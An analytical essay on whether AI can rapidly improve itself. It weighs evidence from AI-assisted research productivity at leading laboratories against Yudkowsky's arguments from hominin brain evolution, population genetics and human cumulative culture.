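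| Share of work that AI speeds up | That share 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

In the 28-day project, the 20 unchanged days now take up 71 per cent of the time. Doubling the speed of the fast part would save only 4 more days, whereas halving the slow part would save 10. By the same formula, if the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads in the R&D Automation Index took no time and everything else took as long as before, the whole would be only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest.

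Anthropic has already met this problem. Human review became a bottleneck as engineers produced more code, and staff now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. Automated review can help. Anthropic tested its Claude reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website. The slow part of the work can therefore shrink too, and the limits in the table apply only if it stays the same size.

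Limited computing power is another reason overall gains can be smaller than personal ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If, as a rough guide, each 1 per cent increase in researchers' work raises research output by a third of a per cent, quadrupling each researcher's work would raise output to only about 1.6 times its previous level, unless the company also bought more computing power for experiments.

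Agents also do work that would otherwise not have happened, and time saved is not a good measure of the benefit of that work. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic had not assigned anyone to spend four years on these errors, which suggests that the fixes were worth less to it than four years of an engineer's time.

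### More code and few more releases

Studies of software development outside the laboratories show that activity can grow much faster than results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding increase in downloads. At the upper figure, developers did 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, or more than twice as much per release.

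Some of the extra code may have improved each release, which a count of releases would miss. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of value, since users have limited time and may not want more programs, however good. Extra code has a more definite use in an AI laboratory, because a faster training program saves money immediately. But experiments per researcher, like a developer's lines of code, are only an intermediate step. That number reached a record at OpenAI in August 2026, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a great deal. The company expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures of activity.

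### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Anthropic uses a stricter test than any of these, which is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. This excludes a one-time jump from an unusually good model and a doubling that came from more chips or staff. In September 2026, Anthropic said in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card that it saw no such doubling. Together with the survey results, this means researchers could believe they were producing four times as much while the company progressed less than twice as fast.

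Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own employees. New evidence came in November from three METR staff who had examined Anthropic's progress from the inside. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes their main findings. Progress had accelerated in late 2025, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%".

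In the same month, according to Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, Anthropic acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised it by a factor of 1.8, just short of a doubling. Both numbers are too uncertain to establish whether AI alone has doubled the pace. Woodhouse concludes that the company has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. But in June Anthropic used that term for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, and in August it found no part of its research that Claude did autonomously.

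METR's report is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up a leading laboratory as a whole, because it comes from outsiders who saw private data and it measures progress rather than lines of code. However, METR used Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, and readers cannot check the data. METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup, but not other causes such as more staff, more data or more computing power for experiments, and it says its estimate of AI's share is a guess. Many forecasters expected faster progress after reading the report. Thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks they should have changed their minds months earlier, because the report mostly confirmed what the companies had been saying.

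### What changed along with the models

Models became more capable in general during these months, but so much else changed that the records cannot show how much of the gain came from general ability.

Lines of code per engineer at Anthropic were constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code itself and engineers no longer had to copy its suggestions. Working habits also changed at OpenAI, where the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, went from modest use at the start of 2026 to daily use by August.

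Spending on agents rose even faster. Cunningham and colleagues note OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, or more than $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. The heaviest users spent more than ten times as much. Some of the extra research therefore came from more resources rather than better models.

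These changes in habits and spending are partly effects of better models. Researchers probably would not have used agents all day if the agents had kept failing, so subtracting everything due to the changes would remove some of the effect of ability. But as with benchmark scores, specialised training could explain much of the improvement, since the records show the largest gains in coding and the smallest in choosing what to study. The growth in troubleshooting and monitoring at OpenAI is slight evidence of a broader improvement, though these tasks have much in common with coding.

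A laboratory could learn more by randomly assigning some of its researchers to use an older model, with the same tools and budget as the others. Cunningham and colleagues call for such a trial because economic models of AI improving AI depend on how much research productivity rises with capability. They put the rise at roughly 9 per cent for each ECI point. If researchers' output typically varies by about half the average, a trial of two models one point apart would need nearly 500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. With models five points apart, the expected difference would be about 54 per cent, and 14 people in each group would be enough.

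## Hominid brains and evolutionary time

Studies of living people cannot show what resources a large gain in general ability requires, because the people they compare have nearly the same brain. Human evolution covers a far larger gain. Hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line, started with brains slightly smaller than a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky treats their history as important evidence that ability can rise without exponentially growing resources. His argument has five steps:

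1. Cognitive ability rose greatly between *Australopithecus*, a small-brained hominin that walked upright, and modern humans.
2. The brain did not grow a hundredfold on the way, although it also had to accommodate better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information.
3. Later stages did not take ten times as long as earlier ones.
4. Natural selection worked in much the same way throughout, so elapsed time is a rough measure of the effort behind each stage.
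5. Each gain in ability therefore did not need many times more brain tissue, or many times more evolution, than the last.

He adds that engineers, who can plan ahead, should find the same gains easier than natural selection did.

### Brain volumes over seven million years

Palaeontologists estimate brain size from the volume of the braincase. The table gives averages from Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, and Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*. The two papers group some fossils differently. The last column uses the 2023 averages.

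| Species | Date (years ago) | Volume in ml, Tattersall and colleagues | Volume in ml, Miller and colleagues | Multiple of a chimpanzee's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | today | 405 | – | 1.0 |
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million | 360–370 | – | 0.9 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million | 446 | 458 | 1.1 |
| *Homo habilis* | about 2–1.5 million | 609 | 609 | 1.5 |
| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | 1.6–1.5 million | 825 | – | 2.0 |
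| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3–0.1 million | 959 | 969 | 2.4 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 | 1,227 | – | 3.0 |
| Neanderthals | 175,000–40,000 | 1,415 | 1,426 | 3.5 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Pleistocene | about 50,000–12,000 | 1,499 | 1,478 | 3.7 |
| *Homo sapiens* | today | 1,330 | – | 3.3 |

Yudkowsky overestimates the human brain at around four times the size of a chimpanzee's. The ratio is about 3.3 today and was about 3.7 in the late Pleistocene. A factor of four is right only for the growth since *Sahelanthropus*. The correction slightly helps his argument, because less extra tissue was involved. The brain tripled in size from *Australopithecus afarensis* to people today, whereas a hundredfold increase would have produced a brain of about 45 litres.

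The claim about time is harder to check, because the result depends on which fossils mark the stages. Between *A. afarensis*, about 3.4 million years ago, and *H. ergaster*, about 1.6 million years ago, average brain volume rose by 379 ml, or 85 per cent. A *Homo sapiens* skull from Herto in Ethiopia, about 160,000 years old, has a volume of roughly 1,450 ml, a further increase of 625 ml, or 76 per cent. The first stage took about 1.8 million years and the second about 1.4 million. A second stage ten times as long as the first would have taken about 18 million years.

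Larger samples also show no slowdown until the very end. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined 14 earlier studies covering 233 fossils. Brain volume doubled about every 1.7 million years on average, but it grew mainly from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago, with little change in the long periods before each.

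Palaeontologists disagree about how hominin brains grew larger. Tattersall and colleagues think that most increases came with the arrival of new species. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, find that brains grew within species, and faster in later species. They analysed 285 fossils and repeated the work 1,000 times with different plausible dates, classifications and family trees. They adjusted for body size, but 184 of the fossils had no body-mass estimate of their own, so they filled in likely values. Miller and colleagues also find that brain growth accelerated.

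The long periods without growth make time a questionable measure of effort. Gingerich infers that average brain volume typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations per generation, about the rate biologists observe for traits in living species. The whole increase over 3.2 million years was about 13 standard deviations. Steady change in one direction at the typical rate would have produced it in about 90 generations, or a little over 2,000 years. Real populations could not have kept that up, since much of the short-term change goes back and forth. But volume hardly changed during about 2 million of the 3.2 million years, so larger brains cannot have needed most of that time to evolve.

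### What the brain's energy use implies

The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, and Yudkowsky bases a second argument on this fact. In a species near evolutionary equilibrium, an extra unit of energy should add about the same amount to fitness, or expected reproductive success, wherever the body uses it. If it added more to fitness in the immune system than in the brain, natural selection would favour individuals with smaller brains and stronger immune systems until the difference disappeared.

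Suppose a mutation reduces the energy the brain needs for the same work to 19 per cent of the body's total. If extra thinking has little value, the brain should shrink to save energy. Hominin brains grew even as their algorithms improved. This resembles the Jevons paradox in economics, where more efficient lighting may lead people to buy so much more light that they spend more on it in total. Yudkowsky concludes that extra brain tissue must have brought significant gains in cognition, and extra cognition significant gains in fitness.

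A simple model shows how strong this conclusion is. In it, the brain initially uses 10 units of energy, and each unit spent elsewhere in the body adds the same amount to fitness. The table gives the brain's energy use at the new equilibrium after either its algorithms become twice as efficient or food becomes so plentiful that each unit of energy it uses reduces fitness by half as much as before.

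| How fitness rises with cognitive work | At first | Algorithms twice as efficient | Energy half as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all beyond the present amount | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| With its logarithm | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| With its square root | 10 | 20 | 40 |

In the logarithmic case, a brain with efficiency e that uses x units of energy adds k log(ex) to fitness, where k is a constant. One more unit of energy adds about k/x, which doesn't depend on e, so better algorithms leave the size of the brain unchanged. If better algorithms did make hominin brains grow, the returns must have been better than logarithmic. That would be evidence against an exponential resource requirement, because logarithmic returns mean that steady gains require exponentially growing resources.

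But the last column shows that when energy is easier to get, the brain grows even if returns are logarithmic. Hominin diets improved. According to Tattersall and colleagues, most authorities think stone tools had to come before the later brain growth, because larger brains needed better food. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that human ancestors escaped an energy limit that still restricts the number of neurons in other great apes. A change in environment that doubled the value of thinking would have had the same effect as making energy twice as easy to get.

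The argument therefore assumes that algorithms improved, that this improvement caused the growth, and that the species stayed near equilibrium. It also assumes that a brain's only disadvantage is the energy it uses. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* describes brain growth as the result of many cycles that reinforced one another, including metabolism. If so, no single cause explains all of the growth. Yudkowsky himself says that the argument gives almost no quantitative information about the returns on brain size.

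### More neurons or better algorithms

Fossils do not preserve neural circuits, so the evidence that the brain's algorithms improved is indirect. Yudkowsky argues that organ size can change quickly under strong selection, so humans would have evolved much sooner if an enlarged *Australopithecus* brain had worked like a human one. The high short-term rates of evolution that Gingerich reports support the claim that size can change quickly. But larger brains may have evolved late because they required better food rather than better algorithms.

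The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues compared species by breaking brain tissue down into a suspension of cell nuclei and counting the neurons. They found that the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* adds that the balance between neurons in the cerebral cortex and those in the rest of the brain is also normal for a primate, so only the total number of neurons is exceptional. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives the usual figure of 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cortex. Gorillas and orangutans have about a third as many in total, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*.

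These counts are less certain than they look. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) argues that the true number of neurons in the human brain could be between 61 and 99 billion. Three studies of the human cortex gave averages of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. The human brain could depart noticeably from the primate rule and we could not detect it from such counts.

The finding also concerns how many neurons a brain of a given size has, not how large the brain is for a given body. An earlier analysis found the human brain only 10 per cent heavier than expected for a primate of human body mass. Miller and colleagues object that this analysis ignored how closely the species are related and included humans in the data used to fit the trend, which pulls the trend towards humans and makes them look more ordinary. Using methods designed to avoid both problems, they found that the relationship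 between brain and body size changed when hominins split from other primates, and again in humans and Neanderthals.

If humans just have more of an ordinary primate brain, the return on hardware was very high, since about three times as many neurons account for the difference between an ape and a person. The energy argument would then lack support for its premise that algorithms improved. If Yudkowsky is right that most of the difference is in the algorithms, the extra tissue mattered less, and the main resource was the millions of years of selection that produced those algorithms. Neither account involves a hundredfold increase in hardware.

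Neuron counts are not enough to decide between the two accounts, just as a computer's transistor count is not enough to tell which program it is running. MIRI's reply to Chollet combines the two accounts by describing a chimpanzee as a smaller brain running "the previous generation of software". There are some signs of reorganisation. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites early measurements in which the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30 per cent of the neocortex in humans and 17 per cent in chimpanzees. But Miller and colleagues found that the human neocortex as a whole is not unusually large compared with other parts of the brain.

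### Brain size as a measure of ability

Brain size does not reliably rank species by cognitive ability. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 97.5 per cent of them in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, leaving only about 6 billion in the rest of the brain. Brain size relative to body size is also unreliable. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* gives the example of capuchin monkeys, which have larger brains for their body size than gorillas but lower cognitive ability. Among living people, brain size accounts for little of the variation in IQ.

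Two of the greatest advances in the hominin record came without larger brains. Australopiths, the group that includes *Australopithecus*, were probably making stone tools more than 2.6 million years ago, and Tattersall and colleagues find no accompanying growth in their brains. They date the start of symbolic thought, probably together with language, to around 100,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* already had a large brain. Average brain volume later fell 11 per cent, from 1,499 to 1,330 ml.

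Both cases support Yudkowsky's view that ability can rise without more hardware. They also weaken his use of the timeline, because the time between two brain sizes may differ from the time between two levels of ability. He mentions tools, campfires and throat anatomy as other signs of steady progress, but gives no measurements that could be plotted as a curve.

The recent shrinkage in brain size is a problem for the energy argument. Tattersall and colleagues suggest that symbolic thinking achieved more with less tissue, which made the surplus tissue a burden. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, brains should shrink when extra cognition or extra tissue brings little further benefit. He accepts that returns may have levelled off recently, and points out that a smaller, more efficient brain need not be less intelligent. The evidence for shrinkage in this comparison comes from only 29 fossil skulls, and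 human bodies also became smaller. But if Tattersall and colleagues are right, the returns on brain size were weakest at the modern human level, which is the part of the curve closest to AI research.

Birth may also have limited brain size, because a baby's head has to pass through the birth canal. Yudkowsky notes that this alone could explain why nobody has a head three times the normal size, even if a brain that size would be superintelligent. He doubts that humans are right at the limit, since some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived their birth. Neanderthal brains were also at least as large as those of people today. He infers that there has been no strong recent selection for larger brains as such.

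Fossils cannot show whether this happened because extra brain tissue added little ability or because extra ability led to few additional surviving children.

### Stronger selection

Natural selection may have acted much more strongly on hominin brains than on earlier ones. Once hominins competed mainly through tools, language and alliances, differences in ability would have mattered more for survival and reproduction. Yudkowsky considers an extreme case in which selection on brains was a thousand times stronger during the last 1.8 million years than before. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* might then have taken as much selection as all earlier brain evolution. He agrees that selection probably became stronger, and that this could explain why growth seems to accelerate.

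His main reply comes from population genetics. If a new mutation raises fitness by a small share s, the probability that it eventually spreads through the whole population is about 2s. The time it takes is about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the size of the population. In a population of 500,000, with generations of 25 years, this gives:

| Fitness advantage s | Probability of spreading | Time to spread |
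|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 generations (22,000 years) |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,750 generations (220,000 years) |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 87,500 generations (2.2 million years) |

Yudkowsky argues that the advantage from each successive improvement to the brain cannot have shrunk very much. If it had, evolution would have almost stopped, and it didn't.

A larger population could have made up for some decline in the benefit of each mutation, because more births bring more mutations. The number of successful mutations per generation is proportional to N × s, where N is the population size and s is the fitness gain from each mutation, so the pace of improvement is proportional to N × s². If s falls to a tenth, the population has to grow a hundredfold to keep the same pace. Population growth could therefore offset a moderate decline in returns, but hardly a steep one.

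A larger gap in the reply is that the formulas describe fitness, not cognitive ability. If the most able member of a group wins most of the mates, a lead of 1 per cent may win as many mates as a lead of 10 per cent. Selection would then stay strong even as gains in ability became tiny. Yudkowsky acknowledges this possibility, which he calls runaway sexual selection. Nobody knows how much of it there was, but he says that the more there was, the less the record implies for AI.

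He also argues that even stronger selection could not have sped evolution up past a certain limit. Selection hardly favours a gene that depends on other genes until those are common, so complex changes have to happen one after another. This would explain why the human brain still looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain despite strong selection, and it makes a hidden thousandfold increase in useful effort less plausible.

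His argument from the lack of rivals is weaker. He reasons that if each improvement were harder than the last, other species should have had time to catch up with the leader. Millions of species are poisonous, for example, and none has far better poison than all the rest. Humans have no close rival today, but Tattersall and colleagues describe several hominin species living at the same time through most of the record, with brains growing independently in at least three lineages of *Homo*. Neanderthals came very close to *Homo sapiens* in brain size. Humans may lack rivals today because they eliminated them, which could have happened even if each improvement was harder than the last.

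### Evolution and engineering

Yudkowsky expects stages that were easy for natural selection to be easy for engineers too, though they could still be hard. His reason is that mutations are blind and each intermediate form has to be useful in itself. Freely rotating wheels are therefore extremely rare in living things, though one exists in ATP synthase, a molecule that cells use to store energy. Engineers build wheels easily because they can picture the finished design. MIRI's reply makes the same point about steel, which engineers use to strengthen buildings but which bones don't contain.

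Engineers could be faster than evolution at every stage and still find the later stages relatively harder. In Yudkowsky's example, they need 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*, even though the second stage took evolution far less time than the first. He would be astonished if this happened, because someone who had built a *Homo erectus* brain would already have nearly all the parts of a human one.

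This reply assumes that engineers build minds in roughly the order in which minds evolved, but language models learned to write and program from human text without first acquiring an ape's skill at moving through a forest. Yudkowsky partly anticipated this. He wrote that if the 80 and 90 years turned out to be true, he would suppose that engineers had matched *Homo erectus* by some method that did not extend to what *Homo sapiens* can do. For machines built so differently from brains, the lengths of evolutionary stages are weak evidence of how difficult the next improvement will be.

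*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* takes nearly the opposite view of evolution. It argues that over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection explored the possible designs and reached similar ones in distantly related animals, and that AI researchers have now reached them too. It concludes that a sudden software improvement of many orders of magnitude is unlikely. The repeated solutions are some evidence that the basic design is good. But all those animals had to evolve in small steps, using living cells and limited energy, so the similarity does not show that other designs would be worse. The essay also argues against sudden jumps, which is compatible with a long series of modest improvements.

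### Why observers see a success

Observers exist only where intelligence evolved, so their history will always contain a success, however unlikely it was. Yudkowsky answers this with a 2012 analysis by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, which builds on an earlier result by the economist Robin Hanson. An example is a large group of lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks. Some of the locks take ten hours on average and others a hundred, so nearly everyone fails. Among the few who succeed, the hundred-hour locks took no longer on average than the ten-hour ones, because only people who were lucky with both kinds are left.

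By the same reasoning, extremely unlikely steps in evolution should be spread fairly evenly over the history of life, whatever their difficulty. If there were five such steps in four billion years, the probability that a particular one took less than 5 million years would be about 0.6 per cent. For 50 million years it would be about 6 per cent. The stage from *Australopithecus* to humans is therefore too short to be a plausible step of this kind. Yudkowsky thinks the same is probably true of the roughly 50 million years since our ancestors were about as intelligent as mice. The origin of life or of multicellular organisms is a better candidate. He doubts that an extremely unlikely earlier step would permanently stop engineers, since they could study animals that already exist.

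This deals with steps so unlikely that most planets would never complete them, but not with more ordinary luck. Suppose the change from ape to human takes 40 million years on average in any one lineage, with the same chance of success every year. Among 20 independent lineages, the first success would come after 2 million years on average, and the first observers would belong to that lineage. They would see a quick, easy transition in their past, although the average lineage would take 20 times as long.

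### What the record rules out

The hominin record is a counterexample to the claim that a large gain in ability always needs orders of magnitude more hardware. Yudkowsky remembers hearing people use that claim to dismiss superhuman AI, but he kept no references.

The difference in brain size between chimpanzees and humans does not rule out every exponential requirement. Human brains are roughly 3.3 times as large. If ten equal steps in ability separate the two species, each step could have required a brain about 13 per cent larger than the one before. If only two equal steps separate them, each could have required a brain about 81 per cent larger. Both requirements are exponential, and nobody has a unit of ability with which to count the steps. A 3.3-fold range is also too small to distinguish an exponential curve from a straight line.

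The increase in computation from chimpanzees to humans is small compared with the increases between AI models. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* assumes that each new level of AI needs about ten times as much training compute, and that each GPT model uses about 100 times as much as the one before. A human brain is 3.3 times the size of a chimpanzee's, so even if humans spend twice as long learning, they use only about 6.6 times as much computation in total. But the step from one GPT model to the next may be larger or smaller than the step from chimpanzee to human, and the figure for brains leaves out the millions of years of selection that shaped them.

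Yudkowsky concludes that an AI might make large gains on existing computers. The hominid record supports this as a possibility but doesn't establish how likely it is. Estimating returns would require knowing how much ability each increase in brain tissue added when the algorithms stayed the same, and how much selection it took to produce each better algorithm. It would also require separating what one human brain can do alone from what people can do with knowledge passed on by others.

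## Individual intelligence and accumulated culture

Better brains alone do not explain why humans reached the Moon and chimpanzees did not, so the fossil record does not by itself show that a better brain brings very large returns. The engineers of the Apollo programme also had calculus, metallurgy and a theory of rocket flight, which other people had worked out over centuries. *Homo sapiens* of 50,000 years ago had brains at least as large as ours but built nothing comparable. The difference between them and the Apollo engineers is mostly cumulative culture, knowledge that each generation learns from the last and adds to, so that it exceeds what one individual could discover. Chollet relies on this when he argues that a civilisation could build superhuman AI but a single mind could not.

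Chimpanzees gain little from human culture, however. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee called Gua alongside their infant son, and after nine months she had not learned to speak. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised another chimpanzee, Washoe, from 1966. She learned more than a hundred signs of American Sign Language, but a deaf child learns far more in the same time.

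A human brain and human culture each achieve little without the other, so no percentage split of the credit between them is correct. A more useful question is what a human brain does better than an ape's. If humans are much better than apes at solving problems alone, a better brain brings large returns by itself. If they are mainly better at learning from one another, much of the return came from knowledge that accumulated outside any single brain, and improving the brain further might add far less.

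### Children and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, compared 105 German children aged two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans living in sanctuaries. Each took the same 16 tests over three to five hours. The physical tests covered space, quantities and causes, such as using a noise to work out where a reward was hidden. The social tests covered copying a solution, communicating, and working out what someone could see or was trying to do. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have outscored the apes by a similar margin on both kinds of test.

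| Tests (% correct) | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tests** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tests** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved a special ability to learn from others, which appears early in childhood and then develops the rest of human thinking. The gap in social learning is hard to explain any other way, but the finding of a tie on the physical tests is much less secure.

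The tie between children and chimpanzees on causality depends on a single trial, in which the participant had to pull in a reward with a stick. Chimpanzees succeeded 74 per cent of the time and children 23 per cent. The children may just have been clumsy. Without that trial, the children's average on causality would be 80 per cent and the chimpanzees' 63 per cent. Herrmann and colleagues noticed the children's lead on the other causal tests, and acknowledged that the human speciality might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions.

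Guessing also makes differences look smaller, because subjects could choose correctly by luck on nine of the ten physical tests. On the noise test, children scored 85 per cent and chimpanzees 61 per cent. If there were two places to choose from, these scores would correspond to knowing the answer 70 and 22 per cent of the time and guessing the rest of the time.

Animals with much smaller brains do about as well as apes on these tests, which is a further reason for doubt. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons and found largely comparable results. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar results for ravens. Either brain size matters little for these skills, or the tests are too coarse to detect what it adds. If the tests are too coarse, a tie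 between children and chimpanzees isn't strong evidence against a difference in general intelligence.

The children were also very young. Though their brains were already more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's, the extra tissue had not yet given them much advantage with physical problems. Human adults would easily outperform chimpanzees, but the study can't separate the effect of later brain development from that of years of teaching.

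### A puzzle box in three stages

*Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (Dean, Kendal and colleagues, 2012) tested whether groups build on what their members discover. Sliding a door on a puzzle box gave access to a piece of carrot. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to some apple, and turning a dial let it slide further still, to grapes. The children, aged three and four, got increasingly attractive stickers instead of food.

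| Group | Individuals | Hours with the box | Got as far as stage 2 | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capuchin monkeys | 22 in the first year, 18 in the second | 53 | 2 | 0 |
| Chimpanzees | 33 in four groups | 30 per group | 4 | 1 |
| Children | 35 in eight groups | 2.5 per group | 4 | 15 |

Chimpanzees did not do much better in four further groups that each included a female trained to solve all three stages. The children taught one another 23 times, always in words, and gave away 215 stickers. The monkeys and chimpanzees never taught one another or voluntarily gave food away. All 15 children who reached the last stage had copied others or received teaching or gifts, whereas most of those who made no progress had not. Dean and colleagues found no sign that theft, bullying by dominant animals or contentment with the first reward had held the animals back. They concluded that teaching,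 imitation and generosity make cumulative culture possible.

But the study did not include children working alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, gave the same box to 35 children one at a time, for up to 20 minutes each, and nine reached the last stage without help. Nineteen failed to solve the first stage, compared with eight children in the groups. In both studies, 56 per cent of the children who solved the first stage went on to the last. Working in a group therefore seems to have helped children solve the first stage more than it helped them build on that solution.

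Reindl and colleagues connect the disagreement to two definitions of cumulative culture. The first requires only that a practice improve as it passes from one individual to another. The second also requires that the practice reach a point that no individual could reach alone. The puzzle box meets only the first definition, while a Moon rocket meets both.

The new result also suggests a considerable difference in individual ability. About a quarter of the children solved the box alone within 20 minutes, whereas 1 chimpanzee in 33 solved it in 30 hours. The box is a physical problem, and Herrmann and colleagues found that children and chimpanzees tied on problems of that kind. The comparison is imperfect because an adult told the children that the box held three kinds of sticker, while the chimpanzees had to share the box and had no instructions. Still, the result is some evidence against the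 view that humans differ from apes only in how they learn from others.

### Accumulation in other animals

The primatologist Victoria Horner objected at the time that Dean and colleagues' data did not show that chimpanzees completely lack cumulative culture. Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't* reports her view that chimpanzees have the necessary elements but are slower to invent behaviours and learn them from others.

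Two experiments from 2024 support part of this. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, none of 66 chimpanzees learned to work a puzzle box in three months. The researchers then trained one animal in each of the two groups, and 14 others picked up the skill. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* describes a two-step puzzle box whose first step brought no reward. Bees never solved it alone, but a third of those that watched a trained bee did. So even animals with brains as small as a bee's can learn from others what they don't discover for themselves. In both experiments, though, people taught the skill to the first animals, and the animals passed it on without improving it.

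There is also some evidence of improvement in the wild. When conservationists moved bighorn sheep to places where hunters had wiped out the original herds, the new herds did not migrate at first. According to *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, their migrations lengthened over decades and generations, and they got better at reaching fresh grass higher up. The review calls the evidence from animals tentative.

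*The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* offers a reason why cumulative culture is so rare. In a tournament between computer strategies, refining a behaviour generally wasn't worth the effort when nobody had refined it yet. A species may therefore have what cumulative culture requires and still gain little from the first refinements.

### Henrich's case for culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the fullest argument that human success comes mainly from shared knowledge. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he imagines a contest between 50 office workers and 50 capuchin monkeys dropped into an unfamiliar African forest without equipment, and says he would bet on the monkeys. The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills faced a similar situation in Australia in 1861. When their supplies ran out, they ate nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people also ate, but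 they didn't prepare it properly, and both died. Intelligence was not enough for them to work out in a few weeks what the local people had learned over many generations.

Henrich adds that people can follow a good method without knowing why it works, and laboratory studies support this. Maxime Derex and colleagues had chains of people adjust weights on a wheel to make it roll faster down a track. The wheels got faster along each chain, but the participants' understanding of the physics did not improve. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such studies, concludes that selectively copying successful solutions is enough for improvements to accumulate. Accumulation is more likely when people pass on knowledge by faithful methods such as teaching and language, and in larger or partly connected groups.

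If skill depends on a group, a small group should lose it. Henrich's main example is Tasmania, which rising seas separated from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island had only a few thousand people and a much simpler set of tools than the mainland. Archaeologists have found bone tools there, but only in older layers. In northern Greenland, an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older Polar Inuit, and the survivors went without kayaks and bows until visitors from Baffin Island reintroduced them about forty years later.

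His 2004 model explains how this could happen. In each generation, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, and β measures how widely the attempts vary, so a few lucky learners may surpass the original. The average skill then changes by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

A population keeps the skill only if this is positive. That takes about 620 people when α is 7 times β, about 1,670 when it is 8 times β, and about 4,550 when it is 9 times β. Each equal step in difficulty multiplies the number of learners needed by 2.7, so the resource required, in this case people, grows exponentially.

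Critics dispute both the cases and the model. Dwight Read argued that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on their environment than on their numbers, and that Tasmanians may have had good reasons to give up fishing. In 2016, Krist Vaesen and colleagues concluded that neither the archaeology nor the records of recent hunter-gatherers supported an effect of population size. They also concluded that the model depended on doubtful assumptions, such as everyone copying the best performer. The Greenland case is stronger because the Inuit lost and regained the tools within living memory, though it is more about losing experts than about group size.

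None of these examples shows that individual ability is unimportant. Burke and Wills had the same kind of brain as the people who knew how to prepare nardoo, so the comparison shows only the value of knowledge when brains are alike. The SMPY studies found that among people with similar knowledge to draw on, the more able achieve more.

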